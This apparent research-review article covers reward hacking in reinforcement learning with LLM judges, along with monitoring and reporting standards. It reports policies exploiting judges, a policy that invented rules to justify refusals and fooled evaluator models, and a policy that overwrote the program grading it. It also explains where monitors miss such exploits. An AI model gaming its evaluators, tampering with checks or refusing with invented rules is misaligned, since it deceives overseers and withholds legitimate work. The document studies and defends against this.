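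In a similar test with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the policy trained with a frozen critic got 82.5% of its facts right, compared with 81.7% for the one with a trained critic. But it had learned to write less, and its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic.

For programming tasks, the critic wrote unit tests. The share of tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a frozen critic but stayed above 39% with a trained one. The policy solved 93.3% of HumanEval problems when trained with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen critic, a difference of only two problems.

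The method depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. A birth year can be checked against Wikipedia, but there is no comparable source for judging whether a letter gives good advice.

Developers can also update the rubric during training. If letters grow to nine pages, they can add a criterion that penalises unnecessary length. This helps when the rubric is incomplete but not when the judge misapplies it, and the new criteria may leave out something else. Wang and colleagues, who studied injected biases in rubric judges, mention two ways to reduce reward hacking, changing the rubric and including criteria for things to avoid, but they didn't test either.

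### Watching the run

A held-out evaluator can show when to stop training. In the run with the fine-tuned judge, GPT-4o's scores revealed a collapse that was not visible in the training reward. An evaluator from another model family is less likely to share the judge's errors, but the policy that invented rules to justify its refusals fooled both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b. Using a panel of judges helps less than the number of judges would suggest, because they often make the same mistakes.

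People should therefore read some of the answers too. In a random sample of 100, the chance of seeing a fault at least once is 95% if it affects 3% of answers, but only 39% if it affects 0.5%. Early samples can miss a rare exploit, so one reading at the start isn't enough. Developers can also use exposure to decide which known exploits to look for first. A sudden rise in the size of the gradient may be another warning, since Ackermann and colleagues saw one when their policy began to exploit the judge.

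Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent that searches training records for reward hacking. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and scores, but isn't told which part of a score came from the injected bias. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy may be exploiting, measures how often that feature appears and narrows down when it began to spread.

The agent flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the judge. Its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each training step separately, missed three of the runs. General-purpose coding agents also flagged all six but mostly estimated the start less accurately. Each run had one injected bias. The comparison included no runs without reward hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

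Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Wu and Tang trained a policy that could overwrite the program evaluating it. They found a pattern in the policy's internal activations that accompanied cheating, and reduced the advantage of answers that showed it. The share of answers that involved cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the policy still solved only 12.0% of the programming problems, up from 1.2%.

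### What researchers should disclose

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard for this kind of training, in which researchers name the judge or rule checker and its version, explain how they extract the final answer from the policy's response, and identify the test grader separately. The test grader matters because the ranking of JEPO and training with a rule checker reversed when a language model regraded the rejected answers.

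They should also report false positives and false negatives separately, measured on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, along with the share of unreadable verdicts. Accuracy on ordinary answers isn't enough, since policies exploited a judge that assessed 97.9% of them correctly.

Papers should report the training reward alongside a gold evaluator's score. They should also give results for both the final checkpoint and the best one, because the best one may come from before a collapse. Repeated runs would show how much of a result is due to chance.

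Researchers also need to compare their reward with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers should therefore test more than one model family and use problems published after the models' training data was collected.

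If the policy supplies its own labels, researchers should report the accuracy of both the labels and the rewards, because the two can differ widely. Gupta and Joshi also ask researchers to release the judge's verdicts and their code. For open-ended tasks, a random sample of the final policy's answers would also be useful, because readers could spot faults that both the judge and the evaluator missed.
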